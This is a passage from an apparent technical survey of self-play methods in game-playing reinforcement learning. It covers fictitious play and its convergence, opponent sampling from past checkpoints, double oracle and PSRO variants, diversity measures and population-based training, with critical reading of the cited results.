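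Sokota and colleagues then trained neural networks in two larger games, versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They compared magnetic mirror descent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in naive self-play. They set both α and η to 0.05√(10,000,000/t), where t counts steps of play, so both fell to 0.05 by the end. To estimate exploitability, they trained a new opponent against each finished policy for 10 million steps. A score of 1 means that this opponent won every game:

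| Policy | Hidden Hex, 1 million steps | Hidden Hex, 10 million steps | Hidden tic-tac-toe, 1 million steps | Hidden tic-tac-toe, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| PPO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Random moves (no training) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The numbers are averages over five training runs. PPO remained easier to exploit than random play, even with ten times more training. Magnetic mirror descent improved in both games. A trained opponent may miss weaknesses, so the true exploitability could be higher than these scores. The test favoured magnetic mirror descent, because the researchers tuned its penalty and step size but used default settings for PPO. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) that PPO already has counterparts to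 all three terms of the update, including a bonus for randomness that acts much like a uniform magnet. The gap may therefore reflect a stronger penalty and better tuning more than a different algorithm.

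## Does playing past checkpoints stop cycling and forgetting?

Optimistic and regularised methods change how an agent learns. Another approach changes the opponents instead, so that the agent keeps playing its past versions as well as its latest one. This idea goes back to fictitious play, a procedure that George Brown published in 1951.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent draws moves at random from everything the opponent has played so far, and chooses a best response to that average. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, traces the procedure in rock-paper-scissors. Both players make the same moves here, and they break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors:

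| Rounds | Move | Total so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | 0.19 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | 0.16 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 0.11 |

After the first round the record contains only rock, so paper is the best response. The players stay with paper until it makes up so much of the record that scissors earns more. They then play scissors until rock earns more, and the cycle repeats. Each run of one move is two rounds longer than the one before. The average policy approaches the uniform policy, with an exploitability of about 2/(3√t) after t rounds, or 0.007 after 10,000.

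The players never stop switching moves, but they switch less and less often. After a million rounds, they repeat the same move about 2,000 times in a row. Their latest strategy is always a single move, with an exploitability of 1.

Naive self-play with best responses cycles through rock, paper and scissors, which also averages out to the uniform policy, but only because the game is symmetric. If a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The naive sequence still spends a third of its time on each move, and an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of 1/3 of a point per game against it. Fictitious play responds to the whole record of past play, so it corrects the proportions.

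In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that the average strategies converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. They may not converge in other games. In Lloyd Shapley's classic counterexample from 1964, each player picks one of three moves arranged in a circle. The first player scores 1 if the moves match, the second scores 1 if their move is one step ahead of the first player's, and otherwise neither scores.

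The only equilibrium of Shapley's game is for both players to choose uniformly at random. In fictitious play, however, they keep cycling through their actions in response to each other, and each phase eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest phase therefore always makes up about a third of the history of play, which keeps the average strategies oscillating. In rock-paper-scissors, the phases grow so slowly that each new one eventually has almost no effect on the averages.

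### How fast the average converges

Robinson's proof allows for extremely slow convergence. With m actions for one player and n for the other, it guarantees an error of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds. For two players with ten actions each, making the error ten times smaller could take 10^18 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error always shrinks as 1/√t, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, so 100 times as many rounds would make it ten times smaller.

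Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, both players pick one of n numbers, and the first player wins a point if they match. The error can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n), but only if ties between equally good moves are broken in an unhelpful way that changes over time. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved that Karlin's rate holds in this game and similar ones if ties always go to the first move on a fixed list. These results left open the possibility that tie-breaking alone caused the slow convergence.

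Wang constructed a ten-action game in which the error of fictitious play after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−1/3), even though there are no ties after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in the others cancels progress in one. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extended this to a rate of t^(−1/k) for any whole number k ≥ 2, using a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player. With 76 actions the rate is t^(−1/8), so making the error ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds.

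These games were built as worst cases. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations of games with random payoffs suggested a rate close to Karlin's, and Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a game guarantee that rate. The slow convergence also depends on play happening in discrete rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a proof that a continuous-time version has an error of order 1/t, and describes newer variants that forecast the opponent's next move, much as optimistic learning does.

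### Learning the average with a neural network

Fictitious play needs an exact best response and a record of the average policy, and both are impractical in a large game. Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, learns approximations of both. As Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, it uses reinforcement learning for the best response and supervised learning, which trains a network to imitate examples, for the average. Each agent has two networks:

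1. In most games the agent follows its average-policy network, and in a small share of games it follows its best-response network. Opponents therefore mostly face the average policy.
2. The best-response network learns by reinforcement learning from all of these games.
3. Whenever the agent follows the best-response network, its moves may enter a memory that holds a random sample of all such moves since training began.
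4. The average-policy network learns to predict the moves in that memory.

This avoids storing every checkpoint and weights the old policies correctly. Suppose one old policy reached a certain position in every game and another reached it in only one game in ten. A player who picks one of the two at random before each game will usually be following the first policy when that position comes up. The memory has the same proportions, because it contains ten times as many of the first policy's moves from that position.

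Robinson's theorem doesn't cover this version, since both networks are only approximate. But this version does output an average policy, which is the kind of policy the theorem is about.

### Why old opponents help more with forgetting than with cycling

Most self-play systems train against old policies, as in fictitious play, but at the end they keep the latest policy instead of fictitious play's average policy.

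Playing past checkpoints can be enough to prevent forgetting. If the agent regularly faces an old opponent that uses an abandoned opening, training keeps rewarding the right reply to that opening.

Playing past checkpoints does not necessarily stop cycling. In fictitious play, the latest policy in rock-paper-scissors stays as exploitable as possible. Small gradient steps don't solve the problem either. In the game xy with a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% per step if both players respond to each other's latest number, and by almost 3% if they respond to the previous one. Optimistic learning instead gives extra weight to the latest opponent.

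Most real games also reward skill, which may matter more than this effect. Still, the xy game shows that training against old opponents can make the latest policy less stable when the game is cyclic. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* also reports that policies cycled under various self-play schemes in a simple environment.

### Rules for choosing the opponent

The simplest rule is to pick old opponents uniformly at random. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated four-legged "ants" and humanoids to compete in games such as sumo. When each agent faced only its opponent's latest version, one side became much better early and the other never recovered. Coevolution researchers had already described this problem, which they called disengagement, so playing old opponents may have helped here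 partly by keeping the two sides balanced.

Bansal and colleagues instead drew the opponent from a window of past versions. If v is the number of the latest version, the opponent's number comes from

$$\text{Uniform}(\delta v,\; v)$$

The agent trains against only the latest version when δ = 1 and against any version since the start when δ = 0. With δ = 0.5, an agent at version 1,000 trains against versions 500 to 1,000. Using only the latest version gave the worst results. Sampling from the whole history worked best for the ant, while sampling from the more recent half worked best for the humanoid, so the best window differed even within one study.

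OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, played 80% of its games against its latest self and 20% against past versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives each past version i a quality score q_i and chooses it with probability p_i, which is proportional to e^(q_i). A new version starts with the highest score in the pool. If the learner loses to version i, the score stays the same. If the learner wins, the score falls:

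$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. Dividing by p_i makes up for some versions being chosen rarely, so on average each score falls in proportion to the learner's win rate against that version. Games therefore shift towards the versions the learner beats less often.

Prioritised fictitious self-play, which DeepMind used in AlphaStar's league, calculates the probabilities directly from win rates. If x_i is the learner's win rate against opponent i, then

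$$p_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j)}$$

Two choices of f are common. The first, (1 − x)^p, favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as p increases. The second, x(1 − x), is proportional to the slope of Elo's curve, so it favours opponents about as strong as the learner.

Suppose the pool has three checkpoints, and the learner beats them 95%, 60% and 20% of the time. The rules divide the games against old opponents as follows:

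| Rule | Beaten 95% of the time | Beaten 60% | Beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x) | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| (1 − x)² | 0.3% | 20% | 80% |
| x(1 − x) | 11% | 54% | 36% |
| OpenAI Five's scores, after 600 games | 13% | 27% | 60% |

The last row assumes equal starting scores, constant win rates and average luck. If the win rates never changed, the hardest checkpoint's share would keep growing towards 100%.

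The (1 − x)² rule saves time but is slow to detect forgetting. Suppose the learner forgets how to beat the first checkpoint, and its true win rate falls from 95% to 50%. That checkpoint should now get 24% of the games. But if the win rates come only from training games, the learner plays it in only about one game in 320, so the estimate changes slowly. A checkpoint with an estimated win rate of exactly 100% gets no games, so the estimate can never be corrected. Separate test matches against the whole pool would solve this but would require more games.

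### What old opponents cost

Many games against old checkpoints are one-sided, so they teach the learner little. Playing checkpoints also produces less training data per game. In naive self-play, the policy can learn from both sides' moves, but systems like these normally don't learn from a frozen checkpoint's moves because the current policy didn't choose them. With OpenAI Five's mix of 80% games against itself and 20% against past checkpoints, this means about 10% less data from the same number of games.

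Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found that old opponents did slightly more harm than good. Big 2 is a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Patwa trained agents either against the current policy or against a mix that included up to 20 saved checkpoints. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of a fixed opponent. "Greedy" and "Smart" are hand-written programs, and Monte Carlo Q is a method that learns to predict the final score of each move:

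| Training | Against random players | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |

Patwa's explanation is that playing against old checkpoints wastes training on "stale mistakes" that the learner can already punish. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With 1,000 games per result, the standard error of the difference between 90.1% and 88.7% is about 1.4 percentage points, as large as the difference. The Monte Carlo Q differences are larger, but each result comes from a single training run, and another run could give a different result.

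The two methods also played the same number of games but got different amounts of training data. When the current policy played itself, it learned from all four seats, but in checkpoint training it learned only from the seats it controlled. This alone could explain the gap. Because the tests used only fixed opponents, they didn't measure cycling, exploitability or performance against old checkpoints. The result is best read as a warning that playing past checkpoints may slow learning when training is short. Patwa suggests that the variety of opponents might help in longer runs.

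### Evidence for a broader mix

Ding (2026), in *ShuttleArena*, compared two mixes of old opponents in a simulated badminton game. For the first 3 million steps, the agent trained against six checkpoints, with a strong preference for the newest, and met hand-written opponents in 5% of games. Some runs then switched to a broader mix:

- 70% historical checkpoints, with more weight on later ones
- 15% recent checkpoints
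- 5% the newest checkpoint
- 10% hand-written opponents

Over five training runs of each kind, agents that kept the narrow mix stopped improving at around 3 million steps, while those switched to the broader mix improved until about 5 or 6 million, although individual runs varied. But the switch also doubled the share of hand-written opponents, so the extra progress may not have come only from older checkpoints. The ratings were also based largely on matches between checkpoints, the kind of opponent that the broader mix trains an agent to beat.

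A larger effect appears in Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Three simulated drones with nets try to catch a fourth. In the main method, each side played half its games against the other side's latest policy and chose the rest by the (1 − x)² rule, with x a score that also rewards quick catches. For comparison, the researchers trained both sides against only the latest opponent. These are the catch rates over 10,000 games per pairing:

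| Pursuers trained against | Evader trained against latest only | Evader trained with prioritised sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Latest plus prioritised old opponents | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The pursuers trained with old opponents also did better against the three other evaders in the study, one of which followed a hand-written rule. Part of their advantage came from crashing less often. Against the evader trained only on the latest opponent, they crashed in 4% of games, compared with 22.5% for the other pursuers. Gavin and Bronz don't report results from repeated training runs, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain in another run.

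Rho and colleagues used a similar mix for simulated robots that box, fence, wrestle and play air hockey. Their agents played the latest checkpoint in 60–80% of games and an older one, chosen uniformly at random, in the rest. In three training runs, the final policy won or drew more than half its games, on average, against every earlier checkpoint tested. This is evidence against severe forgetting, but counting draws makes the test easier to pass. Without a comparison to training against the latest opponent alone, we can't tell whether the older opponents were responsible.

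These results make a mix of the latest and older opponents a sensible default for long runs, but they don't support any particular ratio. None of the four 2026 studies tested whether a mix lowers exploitability.

### What a run's own checkpoints leave out

All of these rules choose among opponents that already exist. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* makes this part of its definition of self-play: every policy in the pool must derive, directly or indirectly, from the policy in training. If π₁, …, π_k are the checkpoints, then testing against the pool gives only a lower bound on exploitability:

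$$\max_i \big[v - u(\pi, \pi_i)\big] \;\le\; \text{exploitability}(\pi)$$

The left side covers only opponents that the training run has produced, while the right side covers every possible opponent. A policy can therefore beat all its predecessors and still lose every game to a strategy that none of them used.

Changing the sampling weights can't close this gap. Suppose that exploiting a weakness takes ten particular moves in a row, and every checkpoint has a 1% chance of making each move. The full sequence then appears about once in 10^20 games, whichever checkpoints the learner plays. Training almost never penalises the weakness, so later checkpoints inherit it.

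Exact fictitious play avoids this problem because it compares all possible moves in every round, so it can find scissors even if the record contains only rock and paper. A neural network is trained to find a best response by trial and error, usually starting from its current policy, and can miss a strategy that requires many unfamiliar moves before it improves results.

More checkpoints from the same run may not add much variety, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to play alike. A pool of 100 may contain only a few styles. Czarnecki and colleagues' argument for training against a population requires the population to cover a whole cluster of styles, but a single run may produce only some of those styles. To get the missing ones, a designer has to bring in outside opponents or train new ones to beat the current pool.

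## How do double oracle and PSRO build a population?

The checkpoints of one training run may all lack the same strategy. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, looks for such missing strategies directly. At each step it finds the policy that does best against the current population and adds it:

1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Write the payoffs between these policies in a table, and solve this small game for an equilibrium.
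3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture. The search covers every policy in the full game, not only those in the table.
4. If neither best response improves on the player's mixture, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the table and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, both players go through the same steps:

| Step | Population | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response | Gain |
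|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None better | 0 |

Naive self-play with best responses goes from rock to paper to scissors and then back to rock. Double oracle goes through the moves in the same order, but it keeps all three and calculates how often to play each. If a win with rock counts double, double oracle finds the correct mixture in those three steps: paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter each.

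In a finite game, the algorithm always terminates. It stops when both best responses are already in the table. Neither response can then improve on the table's equilibrium, which is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game. Every earlier step adds at least one new policy, and there are only finitely many to add.

The number of strategies double oracle adds can depend on luck. In the earlier example with an expert, a novice and three average styles, three strategies are equally good responses to rock. Double oracle finishes with two strategies if it picks the expert, but adds all five if it picks the novice and keeps choosing badly.

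### How slow it can be

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that double oracle can be extremely slow even when there are no ties. In its main example, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number. But the best response to 7, for example, is 8, which earns 2 points, while any higher number earns only 1. If both players start at 0, double oracle adds 1, then 2, and so on through every number.

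A small game can contain a huge number of such choices. Suppose the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The number of states then grows in proportion to k, the number of digits, while the number of policies is 2^k. With 30 digits there are over a billion policies, and double oracle takes hundreds of millions of steps on average from a random start.

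This game has no cycles, since the higher number always wins. Progress is slow because each best response is only slightly stronger than the policy it beats, and keeping a population doesn't help with that.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that double oracle can take exponentially many steps in tree-shaped games such as poker, but their proof assumes that it breaks ties in the worst possible way. They leave open whether it can be this slow in such games without worst-case tie-breaking. They note that in practice tens or hundreds of steps are usually enough, even in games with far too many states to list.

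### From exact answers to trained policies

In a large game, exact best responses are out of reach. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with trained policies and the exact payoffs with simulated matches. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Each player's population starts with one policy that moves at random.
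2. Simulated matches between the policies estimate the payoff table, or meta-game.
3. A solver turns the table into a mixture over each player's policies.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy for each player. Before each training game, the program draws an opponent from the mixture, which stays fixed until training ends.
5. The new policies join the population, more matches fill in the missing payoffs, and the solver runs again.

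The result is a mixture, so a player draws one policy at random before each game and follows it throughout.

Any rule can serve as the solver in step 3, which makes several earlier methods special cases of PSRO. They differ in the mixture that the new policy trains against. Suppose the population contains rock, paper and scissors, added in that order, and a win with rock counts double:

| Method | Weights on rock, paper, scissors | Best response |
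|---|---|---|
| Naive self-play with best responses | (0, 0, 1) | Rock |
| Fictitious play | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Rock |
| Double oracle | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | None better, so it stops |

Self-play that updates continuously fits the same scheme, with all the weight on the policy still in training. In a transitive game, the equilibrium mixture contains only the strongest policy, so double oracle trains against the best policy so far, much as self-play does.

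An equilibrium mixture often gives some policies no weight. A new policy trained against that mixture never meets them and may not learn how to beat them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum share of games. Their best setting in Leduc poker split 40% of games evenly among the policies, so each of ten policies would get at least 4%. The solver that worked best there, a form of replicator dynamics, raises the share of policies that score above the current average.

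### What each step costs

Each new policy requires a full training run, and a run that starts from scratch has to relearn basic skills. The payoff table also grows quadratically with the number of policies in a two-player game, and faster with more players. In a symmetric two-player game, 100 policies make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900, and each pair needs enough matches for a reliable estimate.

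Inexact training also makes the stopping rule less reliable. If an exact search finds no better response, the current mixture is an equilibrium, but reinforcement learning may miss a better response because the training was too short.

Exploitability can rise between steps even with exact best responses. In the earlier disc-game example, the best response to an agent near the centre raised exploitability from 0.1 to 1. Keeping the old agent doesn't prevent this, because the new agent beats it and so gets all the weight in the equilibrium of the two-agent table. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) points out that such increases can be arbitrarily large before the method converges.

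### Training several policies at once

To save time, Lanctot and colleagues also built a parallel version, called deep cognitive hierarchies. The designer fixes the number of levels in advance, and all levels train at the same time, each against a mixture of periodically refreshed copies of the levels below it. Each level updates its mixture from the results of its games, so it doesn't need the full payoff table.

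The researchers tested the parallel version in laser tag, where agents with a limited view score by hitting each other with light beams. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had adapted to their particular training partner. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs, the combined score fell by 34% on one map and 72% on a larger one. With the parallel version, it fell by 5.5% and 15%. There was almost no loss with either method in two other grid games, where agents collected apples or walked to a destination, so the problem depends on how much the agents interact.

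The parallel version is less exact, because the opponents keep changing while a policy trains. In two-player Leduc poker, the parallel version's exploitability levelled off sooner than that of ordinary PSRO. Pipeline PSRO also trains several levels at once, but finishes and freezes them from the bottom up, so the upper levels have already begun training while the lower ones are still changing. McAleer and others introduced it in 2020 and tested it on a short version of Stratego.

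Another way to save training is to store the whole population in one neural network, so that new policies share the skills of earlier ones. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach, called NeuPL, with ordinary PSRO in a card game. After the same amount of play, NeuPL had lower estimated exploitability with each of four solvers. With the equilibrium solver, for example, NeuPL's was 0.142 and PSRO's was 0.193.

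### Mixing at every decision

Ordinary PSRO also levelled off in Leduc poker. It improved faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but neural fictitious self-play eventually became less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this is because PSRO randomises only once, when the player draws a policy before the game. Neural fictitious self-play learns separate probabilities for each decision.

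In an example from Zhang and Sandholm, one of k situations comes up at random, and each player chooses between two actions. Each player therefore has 2^k complete policies, one for every combination of choices. If ties between best responses are broken in the worst possible way, double oracle needs at least 2^(k−1) steps, even though the equilibrium mixes only two policies per player.

XDO, a version of double oracle from 2021, adds actions instead of whole policies. At each decision, the small game allows any action that some policy in the population would take there, so players can combine one policy's choice in one situation with another's choice elsewhere. In this example, each player has only 2k actions to add in total. Zhang and Sandholm note that the number of steps XDO needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game. However, the small game becomes a game tree with many decisions,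 which is harder to solve than a table.

### Steadier progress

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, addressed the rises in exploitability. Instead of the table's equilibrium, their method looks for the mixture that is least exploitable in the full game:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \max_{\pi} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here Δ(Π) is the set of mixtures over the population Π, and the opponent π can be any policy in the game. Exact exploitability can't rise from one step to the next, because the previous mixture is still available after the population grows. In practice, a no-regret rule adjusts the mixture while an opponent keeps training against it, so the guarantee holds only up to training error.

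In the disc example, the least exploitable mixture plays the old agent 99% of the time and the new one 1%, which lowers exploitability from 0.1 to 0.0995. McAleer and colleagues report that exploitability fell steadily in Leduc poker and random matrix games, and was far lower than with double oracle and PSRO.

The anytime method's steady progress can be slow, however. In the disc game, ordinary double oracle's exploitability jumps to 1 before it reaches the equilibrium with at most four agents. The anytime method with four agents is still at 0.096, because each best response to its cautious mixture is close to the previous one. *Self-Play PSRO* tries to speed up the anytime method by also adding the average of a strategy trained during the step, which gives the population a policy that randomises.

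### Gamescapes and diversity

A population can contain an equilibrium and still have little variety. Balduzzi and colleagues describe variety geometrically. They treat each agent's row of results against the population, such as (0, −1, 1) for rock, as a point. All weighted averages of these points form the population's gamescape, which is a triangle for rock, paper and scissors and a line for a transitive game. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change the triangle, although it did change the ratings in the earlier example.

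Double oracle stops once the gamescape contains an equilibrium of the full game. In the disc game, three evenly spaced agents at a distance of 0.1 from the centre are enough to meet this condition, because their even mixture equals the centre. But the best of them may win only 0.087 against the agent (1, 0), while three agents on the rim in the same directions include one that wins 0.87. The even mixture of either trio breaks even against every opponent, but the wider trio can exploit a weak opponent much more.

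Balduzzi and colleagues designed rectified Nash response to keep widening the gamescape:

1. Find the equilibrium mixture of the current population.
2. For each agent in the mixture, train a new version against the agents it beats or ties with, using their equilibrium weights.
3. Add all the new agents and repeat.

In the disc game, training each agent against opponents it beats pushes it outwards and increases its winning margin. Training it against opponents that beat it would pull it towards the centre instead, because it would become more like the strategies that counter those opponents.

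The method aims to increase a measure called effective diversity:

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max\big(\phi(w_i, w_j),\, 0\big)$$

Here p_i is agent i's equilibrium weight and φ is the payoff function. Only wins between agents in the equilibrium mixture count, so an agent that loses in an unusual way adds nothing. Rock, paper and scissors have three wins of 1 point, each weighted by 1/9, so the measure is 1/3. For a population with one dominant agent, it is zero.

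The researchers tested rectified Nash response in Colonel Blotto and in differentiable Lotto, where agents place weighted "servers" on a plane to attract nine customers. It produced the strongest populations in both games at a wide range of training budgets. In Lotto, it was also the only method that enlarged the gamescape at every step. Training against the equilibrium mixture did about as well as training against the whole population equally, so computing the equilibrium brought little benefit here. The training budgets didn't count the matches needed to fill the payoff table. Both games are cyclic, which also favours a method that looks for variety.

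A more serious problem is that rectified Nash response can fail to add a move that beats the entire population, even with exact best responses. For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth move that beats each of the others by 0.3 points. Double oracle finds it as soon as the population contains the other three, because it earns 0.3 against their even mixture while they earn nothing. Rectified Nash response trains rock only against rock and scissors. Against an even mixture of those two, another copy of rock earns 0.5 and the fourth move earns only 0.3, so the method picks rock. The same happens with paper and scissors, so it never adds the fourth move.

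Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that if every agent has its own weakness, the method can fill the population with narrow specialists. Other diversity methods avoid the missing-move problem by keeping the full mixture as the opponent and rewarding a new policy for behaving differently. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested one of these methods, PSD-PSRO, and concluded that diversity alone doesn't reliably produce useful additions to the population.

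### Choosing which policy to add

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute slow progress to solvers that use only the payoff table. They prove that for any such solver and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. The table contains no information about strategies outside the population, so no fixed rule for choosing opponents can reliably lead PSRO to the useful ones early. With different opponents, PSRO could solve some of these games in three steps.

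Their method, Global PSRO, compares several possible additions before choosing one:

1. **Explore.** Form a set of opponent mixtures, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random. A single neural network, which takes the mixture as an extra input, learns a response to each.
2. **Select.** For each response, estimate how exploitable the population's best mixture would be if that response joined. Add the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that training produced to test it.

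The quantity in the second step is population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture over the population can achieve. The anytime method looks for the mixture that achieves this minimum, while Global PSRO uses the minimum to decide which policy to add.

The researchers tested it in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and two sizes of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes simultaneously. These are the estimates of population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs:

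| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSD-PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| PSD-PSRO, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |

The steps include the play used to train and compare candidates, so Global PSRO's lead doesn't come from extra training. Global PSRO also had the lowest scores in Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and the smaller Goofspiel. In tiny Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO with the equilibrium mixture was slightly better. Choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the benefit, which suggests the selection step matters.

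The scores in the table are rough, however. Population exploitability can't rise when a population grows, yet Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps. The estimates must be off by a few hundredths at times, though that is less than the final gap between Global PSRO and the other methods. The results for diversity are also more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. The diversity reward worsened early scores with all four solvers but improved final scores with three.

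### Keeping what earlier games showed

Online double oracle avoids solving the table from scratch at every step by running multiplicative weights over the population during play, but it resets all the weights to equal whenever a policy joins. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) keeps the old weights and gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start.

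This takes only one calculation, because a policy's total payoff over τ past rounds is τ times its payoff against the opponent's average policy σ̄. Its weight is then

$$w(s) \propto e^{\eta \tau u(s, \bar\sigma)}$$

Suppose two existing policies have weights 2 and 1, and a new policy is given weight 3. The new mixture is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), while a reset would give each policy 1/3. Because new policies are best responses to past play, they can get most of the weight in the mixture. A discounted version limits this by dividing the exponent by a constant β.

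If the newly added policies don't take over too much, the error against policies in the final population shrinks in proportion to √(k/T), where k is the population size and T is the number of rounds. The bound for online double oracle has an extra factor of √(ln k). Neither this rate nor the calculation measures how quickly training will find the policies the population still lacks.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in matrix games, Blotto, and small versions of poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice. These are average exploitabilities after 200 best-response checks per player, with payoffs scaled to a common range. In the "noisy" rows, each action of the best response had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one:

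| Game | Reset to equal weights | Virtual double oracle | Discounted version | Ordinary double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Leduc poker, noisy | 0.0218 | 0.0307 | 0.0166 | Not tested |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, noisy | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.155 | Not tested |
| Blotto | 0.0260 | 0.0915 | 0.0086 | About 0 |

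Without a discount, the method did worse than resetting in Blotto and both noisy games, probably because it relied too heavily on early results. With a discount, it did better than resetting in every row, but the researchers chose β for each game after seeing the results. Ordinary double oracle, which solves the payoff table exactly, did better still wherever they tested it. Virtual double oracle is therefore most relevant when the payoff table is too large or too uncertain to solve exactly. The researchers have not yet tested it with neural networks.

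## How do leagues and population-based training work?

PSRO usually trains one new policy per player at a time, against a mixture of opponents that stays fixed while that policy trains. A league trains several learners at once and gives them different opponents and goals. Researchers often call this population-based training, but the term has two meanings. In the broad sense, it covers any training within a population. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), for example, counts fictitious self-play as a special case. In the narrow sense, it is a way to tune hyperparameters, settings such as the step size that ordinary training doesn't change.

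### Copying the better learner

The narrow method comes from Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. It starts with a group of learners that have random weights and random hyperparameters. Each learner then repeats four steps, without waiting for the others:

1. **Train.** Update the network for a while, using the learner's own hyperparameters.
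2. **Evaluate.** Measure the learner's score, such as its average reward over the last 10 episodes.
3. **Exploit.** If the learner is in the bottom 20% of the population, copy the weights and hyperparameters of a random member of the top 20%.
4. **Explore.** After copying, multiply each hyperparameter by either 0.8 or 1.2 at random.

"Exploit" here means copying a good learner, not beating a weak opponent. The copy includes the weights, so the final network has usually trained under a sequence of hyperparameter settings. On 15 tasks in a 3D world, the best of 40 learners averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search with the same number of learners. Copying both the weights and the hyperparameters helped more than copying either alone. Populations of 10 or fewer gave unreliable results, while 20 to 40 learners were enough for consistent gains.

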